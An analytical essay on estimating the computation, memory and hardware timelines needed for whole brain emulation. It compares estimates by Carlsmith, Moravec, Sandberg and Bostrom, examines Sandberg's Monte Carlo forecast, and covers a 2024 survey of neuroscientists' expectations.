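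A network trained to match a neuron accurately isn't necessarily the one that needs the least computation, and the number of layers depends on the kind of network chosen as well as on the neuron. The large cortical neuron is also unrepresentative, because about four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs each.

The experiment can't rule out a need for more computation either. The networks copied a computer model, so they could not reveal any process the model left out. The model also kept synapse strengths fixed, whereas a working brain changes them as it learns.

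### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, avoided the question of neural detail by comparing a piece of the nervous system with a computer program that does a similar job. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement before it sends signals to the brain. Moravec assumed a million such detections, ten times a second, and about 100 computer instructions for each:

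10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

He then multiplied by roughly 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to that of the retina's processing tissue, and got 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, made a similar calculation and got 10^12 to 10^14.

The scaling factor is one weak point. The retina has on the order of 10^8 cells, so scaling by the number of neurons instead of by size would multiply the retina's figure by only about 1,000, giving 10^12. The program also may not do everything the retina does, and Carlsmith notes that some recent deep networks that imitate retinal cells suggest higher numbers. The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain, since it does a fairly fixed job and much of the rest of the brain has to learn and remember.

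Other estimates of this type, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, start from other brain regions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum that took about 10^8 calculations per second, which is 10^4 per neuron, or 10^15 for the whole brain. But whoever built the simulation had already decided how much detail a neuron needs, so scaling it up is close to counting parts. Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight than his own count of signals. He treats the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS isn't much too low.

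### Energy and communication

Merkle also used the brain's energy supply to estimate how many signals it can send. He calculated that a spike uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules to travel a millimetre along a nerve fibre. If the brain uses around 10 watts for signalling, that is enough for 2 × 10^15 of these millimetre-long trips per second, which Merkle took as a rough count of operations at synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom list his range as 10^13 to 10^16. The calculation replaces uncertain counts of synapses and spikes with an estimate of energy use, but it doesn't show how much arithmetic a computer needs to reproduce the effect of each signal.

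Physics sets a much higher limit, which is the basis of Carlsmith's limit method. As Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020) sets out, Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, E is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith quotes a higher limit of 1.6 × 10^22 from a 2016 paper by Sandberg. Sandberg used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half of what the formula gives.

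Turning this into a limit on FLOPS also requires assuming that a computer needs no more than about one operation for each bit the brain erases. This is clearly false for a model that copies the brain in enough detail. The roadmap's molecular model needs 10^43 FLOPS to reproduce an organ that runs on 20 watts, because it has to compute the movements of molecules even when their exact movements don't affect anything the brain does. The assumption is more reasonable for a program that only has to perform the brain's tasks. Even then, Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks matching the brain's performance is unlikely to take more FLOPS than the limit allows.

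The brain probably operates far below this limit. Carlsmith cites a 1998 study by Laughlin and colleagues that found neurons and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy for handling information. Dividing the limit by these factors gives roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits erased per second. This is close to Carlsmith's range for signalling, although that range counts arithmetic operations rather than erased bits.

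The communication method compares the brain with a computer that moves information at a similar rate. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that signals cross between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 of the brain's connections each second. In a small sample of computers, it found that machines could follow about 1.7 × 10^9 connections per second in a standard test for every 10^12 FLOPS of capacity. Dividing the brain's rate by this ratio gives roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOPS. The calculation assumes that brains and computers move and process information in the same proportion. There is little reason to expect this, since most computers separate memory from processing and brains do not. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly and did not check the estimates.

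### Which question each estimate answers

| Method | Operations per second | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Counting parts (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^15 to 10^43 | Cost of copying the brain's mechanism at a chosen level of detail |
| Counting signals (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 10^17 | An amount sufficient to match the brain's performance |
| Scaling up the retina (Moravec) | 10^14 | Cost of doing the brain's work with ordinary programs |
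| Energy per spike (Merkle) | 10^13 to 10^16 | Number of signals the brain can afford to send |
| Landauer's principle | 7 × 10^21 | The most bits the brain could physically erase |
| Communication (AI Impacts) | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Size of a computer with similar internal traffic |

Only the first row directly concerns whole brain emulation. Moravec's figure concerns simulation in the roadmap's sense, because a vision program can do what the retina does by a completely different method, and he used the figure to forecast machine intelligence. Carlsmith's count of signals is closer to emulation because it is based on the brain's own circuits. But he asks only whether a machine could perform the same tasks, and explicitly leaves out whether it would continue a particular person's identity. Anyone who uses his 10^15 FLOPS as the requirement for emulation assumes that whatever preserves task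 performance also preserves everything else an emulation should have.

None of the methods finds the minimum computation needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an existing one, which gives a number that is enough but may not be the minimum. The estimates can therefore help support a claim that hardware will be sufficient by a given date, but they give almost no support to a claim that it will not be sufficient before then.

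### Memory, bandwidth and the rest of the machine

A computer with enough FLOPS may still be unable to run the model, because it must also hold the model's state in memory, read that state quickly enough, and carry signals between its chips. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips, rather than processing power, are now the main hardware limits at the scale of mammal brains.

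The roadmap's spiking model shows how large the difference can be. NVIDIA's H200 chip does 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and can read from that memory at 4.8 terabytes per second. The table gives the number of chips needed to meet each requirement for the model's 10^15 connections, assuming 8 bytes and 10 operations per connection. One column is for updating every connection each millisecond, and the other is for updating a connection only when a spike arrives, which is assumed to happen once a second.

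| Need | Chips, every millisecond | Chips, only on spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 150,000 | 150 |
| Holding the state | 57,000 | 57,000 |
| Reading the state | 1.7 million | 1,700 |

If the model updates constantly, reading memory takes about eleven times as many chips as the arithmetic. If it updates only on spikes, both needs shrink a thousandfold, and nearly all the chips are needed only to store the data. A forecast based on FLOPS alone would be too low in both cases. These figures also assume ideal performance, but chips rarely reach their top speed, and they read scattered pieces of memory much less efficiently than long blocks.

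Running a brain model at a hundredth of real-time speed reduces the arithmetic and bandwidth it needs to a hundredth, but it still needs just as much memory. A program can use less memory by recalculating data instead of storing them. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, according to Carlsmith, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store every synapse, so his program regenerated the anatomy at each time step. This works when a program generates the connections by rule, but a scanned brain's particular connections would have to be stored.

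Memory and communication have also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak FLOPS have grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the connections between chips. In their comparison, El Capitan, a current American supercomputer, is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but has only about 540 times as much memory. El Capitan's 1.74 × 10^18 FLOPS exceed the roadmap's printed requirement for a spiking-neuron model, but its 5,400 terabytes of fast memory fall short of the 8,000 that the same model needs.

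Zanichelli and colleagues estimate hardware needs for two kinds of model. The simpler one uses the spiking neurons that need the least computation, and synapses whose current rises and fades. The more complex one uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments, and synapses that temporarily weaken or strengthen with use. They assume 16-bit arithmetic and update the whole model at fixed time steps. On these assumptions, a single modern GPU has enough computing power and memory to model the worm *C. elegans* or the fruit fly. A mouse brain would probably need a fairly small cluster of GPUs. A human brain would need a very large cluster, and the more complex model would need one close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which has 100,000 H100 chips.

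These estimates assume that the connections between chips don't slow the machine down, which Zanichelli and colleagues say may not be true in practice. A typical model updates every 0.1 milliseconds, so to run in real time, all the chips must finish their calculations and exchange their spikes within that interval. Adding chips reduces the arithmetic each one must do, but makes coordinating them harder. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive would cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller in large, dense networks with a lot of activity, and Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to run this way because their voltages change continuously.

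An emulation could need more computation than either model does. Both leave out glia, slow chemical signals, and the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories, so a human emulation of either kind couldn't remember anything new for long. More detailed neuron models might have hundreds of compartments, which would increase the computation in proportion.

Numerical precision affects all of these needs. The studies Carlsmith reviews suggest that a synapse's strength carries only a few bits of information, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate for signalling. If so, a project could use the cheap low-precision chips that AI companies buy. But even if synapse strengths can be stored at low precision, the rest of the calculation may need more, because rounding errors can build up when a program updates a neuron's state thousands of times a second.

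Published memory requirements need as much checking as the FLOPS estimates. The roadmap's appendix gives 1.12 × 10^28 bits for a model with 10^15 compartments and 14 bytes in each, but multiplying these gives 1.12 × 10^17 bits. The printed figure is too large by a factor of 10^11, which is the number of neurons, so the calculation seems to have counted them twice. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger figure as the top of the roadmap's range for storage. They also give 10^30 FLOPS as the top of its range for processing, omitting its figure of 10^43 for modelling single molecules.

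An emulation also needs a simulated body and an environment to interact with. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10^14 FLOPS for the body and several times that for an environment convincing to all the senses. Together, these would be a noticeable share of the total computation only for the coarsest brain models.

The computation for building the model may be a much larger omission. Before an emulation can run, its builders have to adjust its parameters until it matches measurements from real brains. Zanichelli and colleagues give no general estimate for this step because the amount of computation varies so much with the model, the data and the fitting method. In artificial neural networks, the equivalent step, training, can take far more computation than running the trained network. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but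 took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

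## From requirement to date: the arithmetic and its errors

Turning a requirement into a date takes one line of arithmetic. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, credits the idea to Toby Ord, a philosopher who took part in the Oxford workshop. Let R be the requirement as a power of ten, so that R is 18 for a model that needs 10^18 FLOPS. Let H be the computing power a project can afford in a starting year t0, also as a power of ten, and let y be the years per tenfold. The date is then

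T = t0 + (R − H) × y

R − H is the number of orders of magnitude still to go, and each one takes y years. On the slower of the roadmap's two price trends, the one for ordinary computers, $1 million bought 2.33 × 10^12 FLOPS in 2007, so H is 12.37, and y is 6.36 years. A spiking-neuron model that needs 10^18 FLOPS was therefore 5.63 orders of magnitude away in 2007, and would be reached about 36 years later, in late 2042.

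### Bigger budgets, slower runs and better algorithms

Spending ten times as much adds 1 to H and brings the date forward by y years. Raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion therefore gains 3y years, which is 19 years on the slower trend and 11 on the faster one. Modelling a smaller brain has the same effect. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse brain has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human one, so a mouse emulation should come 19 or 11 years before a human one at the same price. Both changes gain more years when hardware improves more slowly.

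A project can also run its model slower than real time. Running at a hundredth of real-time speed lowers R by 2, which brings the date forward by about 13 years on the slower trend. Izhikevich's simulation of 10^11 neurons, which the roadmap lists under 2005, is an extreme case. It ran on a cluster of 27 processors and took 4.2 million seconds, or seven weeks, to simulate one second, which reduced the required computing speed by 6.6 orders of magnitude. On the slower trend, the same money would not buy a real-time version of his very simple model until 42 years later.

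According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, halving an emulation's speed roughly halves its price as long as computation makes up most of the cost. A slower run needs just as much memory, so it saves little once memory is the main expense. A forecaster should therefore calculate separate dates for processing and memory and use the later one. For a model that includes the cell's small molecules (metabolites), the roadmap's memory table gives 2029 for $1 million, while its processing table gives 2044 or 2087, depending on the trend. Running the emulation more slowly can bring the processing date forward, but the memory requirement still rules out any date before 2029.

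The formula also treats the requirement as fixed. Sandberg and Bostrom chose to assume no improvement in algorithms, which they call conservative. Suppose instead that better algorithms cut the requirement tenfold every z years. The gap then closes from both sides:

T = t0 + (R − H) / (1/y + 1/z)

With six orders of magnitude to go, a y of 4 and a z of 10, the wait falls from 24 years to 17.

### Why rough numbers seem to be enough

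The date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, so if hardware improves tenfold every y years, multiplying the requirement by k delays the date by only y × log10(k) years. For example, if hardware is a million times too weak and improves tenfold every four years, the wait is 24 years. If the model needs ten times as much computation as expected, the wait is 28 years. If computing power instead grew by a fixed amount each year and still met the original requirement in 24 years, meeting the larger one would take about 240 years.

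Sandberg and Bostrom rely on this when they write that an extra order of magnitude adds only about five years, so "exact numbers are not necessary". Their argument is good, and it applies to more than the requirement. The price of chips, the number of synapses and the efficiency of the program are factors in the same multiplication, so a tenfold error in any of them also shifts the date by y years.

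Independent errors also partly cancel. If a requirement is the product of three numbers, each with a typical error of a factor of ten, the typical error of the product is √3 (about 1.7) orders of magnitude. If hardware improves tenfold every four years, the date is off by about seven years, which is a smaller error than in many forecasts of new technologies.

Errors in the factors stop cancelling when the forecaster is unsure what level of detail is required, because a finer level raises all the factors at once and the errors add up.

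### The roadmap's own dates

The table gives the roadmap's dates for the three middle levels of detail on its scale. The roadmap's dates for the faster trend fit a budget of $100 million, so the table also shows the dates the same formula gives for $1 million.

| Level | Printed FLOPS | Faster trend, as printed | Faster trend, $1 million | Slower trend, $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2026 | 2042 |
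| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2041 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolites | 10^25 | 2044 | 2052 | 2087 |

In the printed dates, the choice of level of detail shifts the date by 25 years on the faster trend and 45 on the slower one. The choice of trend shifts it by 23 years for spiking neurons and 43 for metabolites. With both trends at $1 million, the choice of trend matters less, shifting the date by between 16 and 35 years, while the effect of the level stays about the same.

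The choice of trend matters more for the finer models because a difference in y is multiplied by the number of orders of magnitude remaining. The error in a distant date therefore can't be attributed to the requirement alone, even if the trend looks well established.

As Sandberg and Bostrom expected, small errors in the requirements have little effect on the forecast dates. Correcting a tenfold error in one of their printed requirements moves its date by four to six years. But their figure for spiking neurons is too low and their figure for electrophysiology is too high. Correcting both reduces the difference between them from four orders of magnitude to two, which halves the gap between their dates.

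The roadmap's mid-century date for electrophysiological models is also less certain than it seems. On the faster trend, $1 million is enough by 2041, but on the slower trend a project would need $1 billion to meet that date, and would do so only in 2049.

### How the errors combine

A forecaster who is unsure of both the requirement and the growth rate can calculate how much each contributes to the error in the date. Write X for R − H, and assume for now that H is known exactly and that R and y are independent. The variance of the wait is

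Var(Xy) = E[X²y²] − (E[Xy])²

where E means the average over the possible values. For independent quantities, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so this equals

E[X²] E[y²] − E[X]² E[y]²

The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. Substituting that for E[X²] and E[y²] and multiplying out leaves

Var(T) = E[y]² Var(R) + E[R − H]² Var(y) + Var(R) Var(y)

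Bohrnstedt and Goldberger (1969), in *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables*, credit this standard result to Goodman. It doesn't require normal distributions. The first term is the error from the requirement, the second is the error from the growth rate, and the third arises because a large error in one increases the effect of an error in the other.

Take a case with six orders of magnitude to go, give or take three, and four years per tenfold, give or take one (all standard deviations). Three orders of magnitude is roughly one step on the roadmap's scale around the level of electrophysiology. The terms are:

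- requirement: 4² × 3² = 144
- growth rate: 6² × 1² = 36
- both together: 3² × 1² = 9

The total variance is 189, which gives a standard deviation of 13.7 years. The central forecast is 24 years away, so the range within one standard deviation is about 10 to 38 years. Uncertainty about the requirement alone accounts for 76% of the variance.

If the forecaster learned the exact growth rate, the error would fall only from 13.7 years to 12. Learning the exact requirement would cut it to 6 years, close to the error that past technology trends suggest at this distance. Even halving the uncertainty about the requirement, to 1.5 orders of magnitude, would cut the error to 8.6 years. In a case like this, research on brains improves the forecast far more than better data on chips.

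As the distance grows, uncertainty in the growth rate matters more relative to uncertainty in the requirement. The first two terms are equal when the uncertainty in R, as a share of the distance, matches the uncertainty in y, as a share of its average. In the example, these shares are 50% and 25%. If the distance were twelve orders of magnitude instead of six, both would be 25%, and the growth rate would matter as much as the requirement. The metabolite model was about twelve orders of magnitude away when the roadmap came out.

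If H is uncertain, its variance adds to that of R. The added variance can be substantial, since at recent prices the choice between 8-bit and 32-bit arithmetic changes H by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

A standard deviation can also hide the shape of the uncertainty. Suppose there are only two possibilities, equally likely: either a coarse model works and hardware is three orders of magnitude short, or only a fine model works and hardware is nine orders short. The average is still six and the standard deviation still three. If hardware improves tenfold every four years exactly, it becomes sufficient after either 12 or 36 years, and neither possibility gives the average of 24. Levels of detail come in steps like this, so giving a date for each level is more informative than giving the average.

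### When growth slows

The argument for rough numbers uses today's growth rate. But if the requirement is ten times larger, the extra improvement comes at the end of the wait, and the time it takes depends on how fast hardware is improving then. Suppose the first tenfold improvement takes four years and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before.

| Orders of magnitude to go | Steady growth | Slowing growth |
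|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 years | 15 years |
| 6 | 24 years | 40 years |
| 9 | 36 years | 83 years |

Overestimating and underestimating the requirement by three orders of magnitude no longer shift the forecast date by the same amount. If the estimated requirement is six orders of magnitude away, an overestimate makes the forecast 25 years too late and an underestimate makes it 43 years too early. The seventh tenfold increase alone takes 12 years. R and y are also no longer independent, because a higher requirement means waiting through the slower years, so the variance formula understates the spread.

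The slowdown is hard to estimate confidently from historical data. Sandberg tried by fitting S-shaped curves, which rise exponentially and then level off, to many random resamplings of past computer prices and speeds. The middle 90% of the resulting projections for 2100 ran from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 MIPS per dollar. This range spans 37 orders of magnitude, more than the 28 between the roadmap's coarsest and finest requirements.

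The top of the range, 3 × 10^52 instructions per second for a dollar, is physically absurd. Sandberg himself cites a limit of about 10^40 operations per second for each kilogram of a computer that stores its bits in single atoms. At that limit, a dollar would have to buy three billion tonnes of computer. The curves are fitted to past data and don't include physical limits.

Sandberg also tried a pure exponential, which gave a later median date for emulation than the levelling curves did (2115 against 2064), even though it never levels off. One reason is that a single exponential fitted to the whole record follows its long-run average and misses the faster growth after 2000, while an S-curve can bend to fit it. Both medians also include delays from other ingredients. The choice of curve therefore moved the median by about half a century, with the assumptions about brains unchanged. Joining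 several exponentials doesn't solve the problem, he points out, because a forecaster can place the last bend near the end of the data and get almost any future rate.

The other reason is that the median of 2064 leaves out the futures in which emulation never arrives.

### Requirements that have no date

If computing power levels off for good, a requirement above the ceiling will never be met. The formula gives a date anyway, because it assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which eventually reaches any level. Sandberg therefore writes of the intersection "if it exists". In 20% of his scenarios with levelling curves, hardware never became good enough. If those scenarios count as "never", the date by which half of all scenarios have succeeded shifts from 2064 to between 2064 and 2080.

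With a different set of historical data, 51% of the scenarios failed, yet the median date among the rest was 2059, five years earlier than with the first set. Scenarios that succeed despite a low hardware ceiling tend to have modest requirements, so they finish early. A median date quoted without the share of failures can therefore make a worse hardware outlook look better.

Sandberg warns against treating the 20% as a serious estimate, and a possible unit error is another reason for caution. He says emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS, which he describes as roughly the level of proteins. But the roadmap's requirement for that level is 10^26 FLOPS, or about 10^20 MIPS. He may only have mislabelled the unit. If the error is also in the simulation, its requirements are a million times too high, its hardware dates are decades too late, and too many of its scenarios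 fail.

Physics gives a rough idea of which levels are at risk. If each operation erased just one bit, an optimistic assumption, Landauer's principle implies that a model at 10^22 FLOPS would need at least 29 watts at room temperature and one at 10^30 FLOPS about 3 gigawatts, the output of a few large nuclear reactors. The molecular model at 10^43 FLOPS would need more than 100,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle use less power, but nobody has built a large machine that works this way. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is currently unrealistic to emulate even a single neuron atom by atom for long enough to be useful. The roadmap's date of 2201 for the molecular model is therefore best read as only the year when the extrapolated trend reaches 10^43 FLOPS.

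A permanent ceiling is harder to defend for the coarser levels. Sandberg concedes that physical limits need not set a minimum price for computation, and that a rich enough civilisation could buy more of it. His model keeps budgets between $1 million and $1 billion for ever, but if the ceiling were only a few orders of magnitude too low, economic growth alone would eventually allow a project to exceed it.

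### What is left of the three claims

These failures affect the sufficiency claim and the not-before claim in different ways.

| What goes wrong | Sufficient by the date? | Not before the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth is slower than assumed | Fails | Holds |
| The true requirement is far higher | Fails | Holds |
| The true requirement is far lower | Holds | Fails |
| The true requirement is above the ceiling | Fails | Holds, because hardware never suffices |

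In every row, the arrival claim would be true only by coincidence. Slower growth makes hardware more likely to be the last ingredient to arrive, but it also makes the forecast date wrong.

The two claims need opposite assumptions, so no single date is safe for both unless the uncertainty is small. A forecaster who wants the sufficiency claim to be safe must assume slow growth and a high requirement, which gives a late date, or no date if the requirement is above the ceiling.

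Sandberg and Bostrom define their earliest date as the first year with enough resources for an emulation "on a given level at a certain price". People who quote the date often drop the condition. Without it, the earliest date is the one for the coarsest level that might work. The coarsest level with a processing estimate in the roadmap is a model of the average activity of neuron groups. For $1 million, the slower trend gives 2023 for that level, and the faster one gives 2008 as printed or 2015 when corrected, all of which have passed. To defend a not-before date that is still in the future, a forecaster first has to show, with evidence from neuroscience, that such a coarse model can't work.

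## Putting probabilities on levels of detail

A forecaster who doesn't know which level of detail a brain emulation needs can still estimate how likely each level is to be the one needed. Combining these probabilities with a forecast date for each level gives the chance that emulation will be possible by any given year. So far, the probabilities have come almost entirely from expert opinion.

### The Oxford poll

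The organisers of the 2007 Oxford workshop took an informal poll on the level of detail that emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom report a consensus at levels 4 to 6 of their scale, which cover spiking neurons, electrophysiology (compartment models) and metabolites. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two suggested that the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, which track the states and locations of protein complexes, but that most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5.

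The poll was small, with 13 named participants besides Sandberg and Bostrom, not all of whom studied neurons professionally. The participants also had different standards of success. Fiala thought emulation would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, but probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels and the cell's chemistry contribute. Others thought even the features specific to one person's brain would need level 5.

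An emulation may also need more than one level of detail. In his 2014 interview with MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Koene said he expected a mix, with most of the work at one level and finer detail in some places. He called this strictly a hunch. If the finer detail has to be in the running model, even a small amount greatly increases the computation needed. By the roadmap's figures, a whole brain takes 10^18 FLOPS at level 4 and 10^25 at level 6. Modelling just 1% of the brain at level 6 would take 10^23 FLOPS, 100,000 times as much as the rest at level 4. The level 6 part would need less computation than the rest only if it were smaller than one ten-millionth of the brain, or about 9,000 neurons.

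### From opinions to a distribution

Sandberg built the workshop's consensus into his 2014 model. It is a Monte Carlo model, which means that a computer draws a random value for each unknown quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Each of the 100,000 scenarios follows the same steps:

1. Draw a level of detail from a bell curve centred around electrophysiology, with a standard deviation of one level, and look up how much computing power it requires.
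2. Draw a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely.
3. Draw a future for computer prices by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resampling of past data.
4. Find the year, if there is one, when the budget buys enough computing power.
5. Draw a year within the next 30 when serious research on scanning begins, and add a scanning time of about 10 years, give or take 10.
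6. For the neuroscience that turns a scan into a working model, add a much more uncertain time, with a standard deviation of 30 years, to the same starting year.
7. Take the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

Because of the last step, the final date is usually later than the date forecast for any one ingredient. If three independent ingredients each had a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, the chance of having all three by then would be 12.5%.

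Some of the distributions are crude. The simulation makes any negative scanning time positive, so in about 5% of scenarios a project scans a whole human brain within a year of starting. The bell curve also gives very little weight to fine detail. If it is centred on level 5, the chance of drawing level 8 or finer is about 0.6%, although two of the 15 or so people at the workshop thought such detail might be needed at first.

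Sandberg's model also treats its draws as more independent than they should be. A coarse model needs less computing power but more theory. Scenarios with a coarse level of detail get the lower computing requirement without a longer wait for the neuroscience, which makes some early dates too likely.

### What the medians leave out

Sandberg used a dataset by Koh and Magee for his main results, and repeated the exercise with older data from the economist William Nordhaus.

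| | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Median date, if emulation succeeds | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of the successes | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Successes that come before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |

The rows below the first describe only the scenarios in which emulation succeeds. Counting the failures lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 from 50% to 40%, and with Nordhaus's data the chance never reaches 50%. Both results also assume that emulation is possible in principle, because Sandberg saw no way to put a probability on that.

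Hardware is the final obstacle about equally often with either dataset, in 65% of all scenarios with Koh and Magee's data and 67% with Nordhaus's. These figures include scenarios in which emulation fails for lack of hardware. The percentages for hardware arriving last, 56% with Koh and Magee's data and 32% with Nordhaus's, must exclude failures, because 51% of scenarios with Nordhaus's data fail for lack of hardware. The main difference is that hardware more often prevents emulation, rather than delaying it, with Nordhaus's data.

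### Overshoot

If computing power is sufficient before the other requirements for human emulation are met, there will be some to spare when the first emulation becomes possible. Sandberg measures this overshoot by how many human emulations $1 million could run in that year. He chose $1 million because an emulation costing about that much would be roughly competitive with a human worker.

When hardware is the last ingredient to arrive, $1 million pays for between 0.001 and 1 emulation, because the first project can afford only one and has a budget of $1 million to $1 billion. People would have time to adjust while the price fell. When another ingredient arrives last, $1 million most often pays for fewer than 1,000 emulations, but Sandberg gives several billion for the more extreme quarter of outcomes and 10^16 for the most extreme tenth. In those cases, whoever made the breakthrough could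 immediately run a huge workforce of emulations, or run a few very fast.

The largest numbers are hard to believe. Running 10^16 spiking models of 10^18 FLOPS each would take 10^34 FLOPS. Even if each operation used only the minimum energy for erasing one bit at room temperature, the computation would draw about 29 terawatts, more than humanity now uses for all purposes. Sandberg's model estimates the energy an emulation would need but doesn't include its cost in the project's expenses, and he is unsure how plausible the extreme cases are.

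A more moderate overshoot is a serious possibility, and the model may understate how often it happens. The biggest overshoots happen when a coarse model is enough but the breakthrough comes late, and these two conditions tend to occur together if coarse models need more theory.

### Should computing costs have a floor?

Robin Hanson, an economist who attended the Oxford workshop, criticised an early version of the model on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In that version, which used Nordhaus's data, the cost of computing levelled off and came close to its floor by about 2040. Hanson could accept physical limits and slower progress, but found it "crazy implausible" that computing would permanently stop getting cheaper so soon. That would mean growing a brain remained cheaper than computing one, even though evolution is unlikely to have found the most efficient design. He also objected that if budgets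 never grow, economic growth must have stopped as well.

The comparison with biology is weaker than it looks. Brains show that matter can think using few resources, but not that a computer can efficiently reproduce all the chemistry in a brain. If emulation needs a fine level of detail, it could require more resources than a brain indefinitely, even if other kinds of artificial intelligence could run efficiently.

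Hanson is right about budgets, but growth would help only slowly. If budgets grew by 3% a year, they would increase tenfold every 78 years, so a project that was three orders of magnitude short would have to wait more than two centuries. Such a project would become affordable eventually, but this makes little difference to forecasts for this century. The $1 billion limit matters more in the short run, since companies already spend several times that on a single AI supercomputer.

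In a later version, Sandberg added the pure exponential, which has no floor but lacks the S-curves' fast early growth. Its median date was 2115, and the middle half of its dates ran from 2101 to 2129. Under this model, hardware is usually the last requirement to be met, and overshoot is mild.

A date of 2115 is surprisingly late even for slow growth. On the slower of the roadmap's price trends, a project with the model's median budget of $32 million could afford a level 6 model by about 2077, 38 years earlier. The suspected unit error, a factor of a million in the model's requirements, would account for the whole gap at 6.4 years per tenfold improvement. A slower fitted growth rate could also account for part of it.

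Growth that slows gradually but never quite stops is more plausible than either a permanent floor or an exponential with no end, so neither curve is a good description of what to expect. A gradually slowing curve would produce fewer failures and more very late dates than the S-curves. GPU prices since 2008 have improved at about the long-run rate or somewhat more slowly, which counts against the fast growth that the S-curves picked up.

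### Why an average date misleads

For the faster trend, Sandberg and Bostrom give 2019 for level 4 and 2044 for level 6. A forecaster who thinks these two levels equally likely, and rules out all the others, gets an average of about 2031. A government that aimed to have rules for emulations ready by then would be 12 years late if level 4 is enough, or 13 years early if level 6 is needed.

The average can also look better supported than it is. Because 2031 is close to the roadmap's date for level 5, 2033, a reader might mistake it for a forecast based on compartment models, which this forecaster has ruled out.

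Medians have a different problem, which is that a small change in the odds can move them by decades. With equal odds, half the probability falls on 2019 and half on 2044, so any year in between is a median. If the forecaster gives level 4 a 51% chance, the median is 2019, and at 49% it is 2044. Nobody's opinion about neurons is precise enough for that two-point difference to justify moving a forecast by 25 years. And if the forecaster puts any probability on "never", there is no average date.

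The full distribution avoids these problems. It puts the chance that hardware is sufficient at 50% from 2019 and 100% from 2044. But it still depends on the 50% assigned to each level, which the forecaster may have chosen only because they saw no reason to prefer either. Dividing the same possibilities into four equally likely levels instead of two would give a different answer.

Forecasters could instead publish a separate date for each level without assigning probabilities, as in the roadmap. That way they don't claim knowledge they lack. But readers who have to make a decision will still need to weigh the levels, and may pick the date they like best.

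Another option is to give a range of probabilities. Suppose the forecaster can only say that the chance of level 4 being enough is somewhere between 30% and 70%. The chance that hardware is sufficient by 2030 is then also 30% to 70%. If the hardware trend holds, the chance for 2044 is 100% whatever the weights, so only the 2030 claim depends on an opinion about brains. However, the ends of the range are judgements too, and a cautious forecaster can make it so wide that it gives almost no information.

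The most useful format is probably a hardware date for each level of detail, with a range for the probability that the level is enough. Forecasters can then revise the probabilities as experiments test which level is enough, without recalculating the dates.

### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie collected the largest recent set of opinions for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Between August and October 2024 they invited specialists in how brains store memories, and people listed in the programmes of a large computational neuroscience conference, to take a survey. They received 312 responses, 230 of them complete. The response rate was 12% among the specialists and 7% among the conference group. The invitation mentioned only a survey on the neuroscience of memory, which reduces the risk that emulation enthusiasts were overrepresented among those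 who replied.

The survey, which defined emulation much as the roadmap does, asked when somebody would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. For each species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that this would have happened. The median answers for a human were 2075, 2125 and 2200.

These dates are approximate because respondents had to choose from a list on which 2095 was followed by 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". An answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. The spread from 2075 to 2200 reflects a typical respondent's uncertainty but not the disagreement between respondents, so a distribution that combined everyone's answers would be wider.

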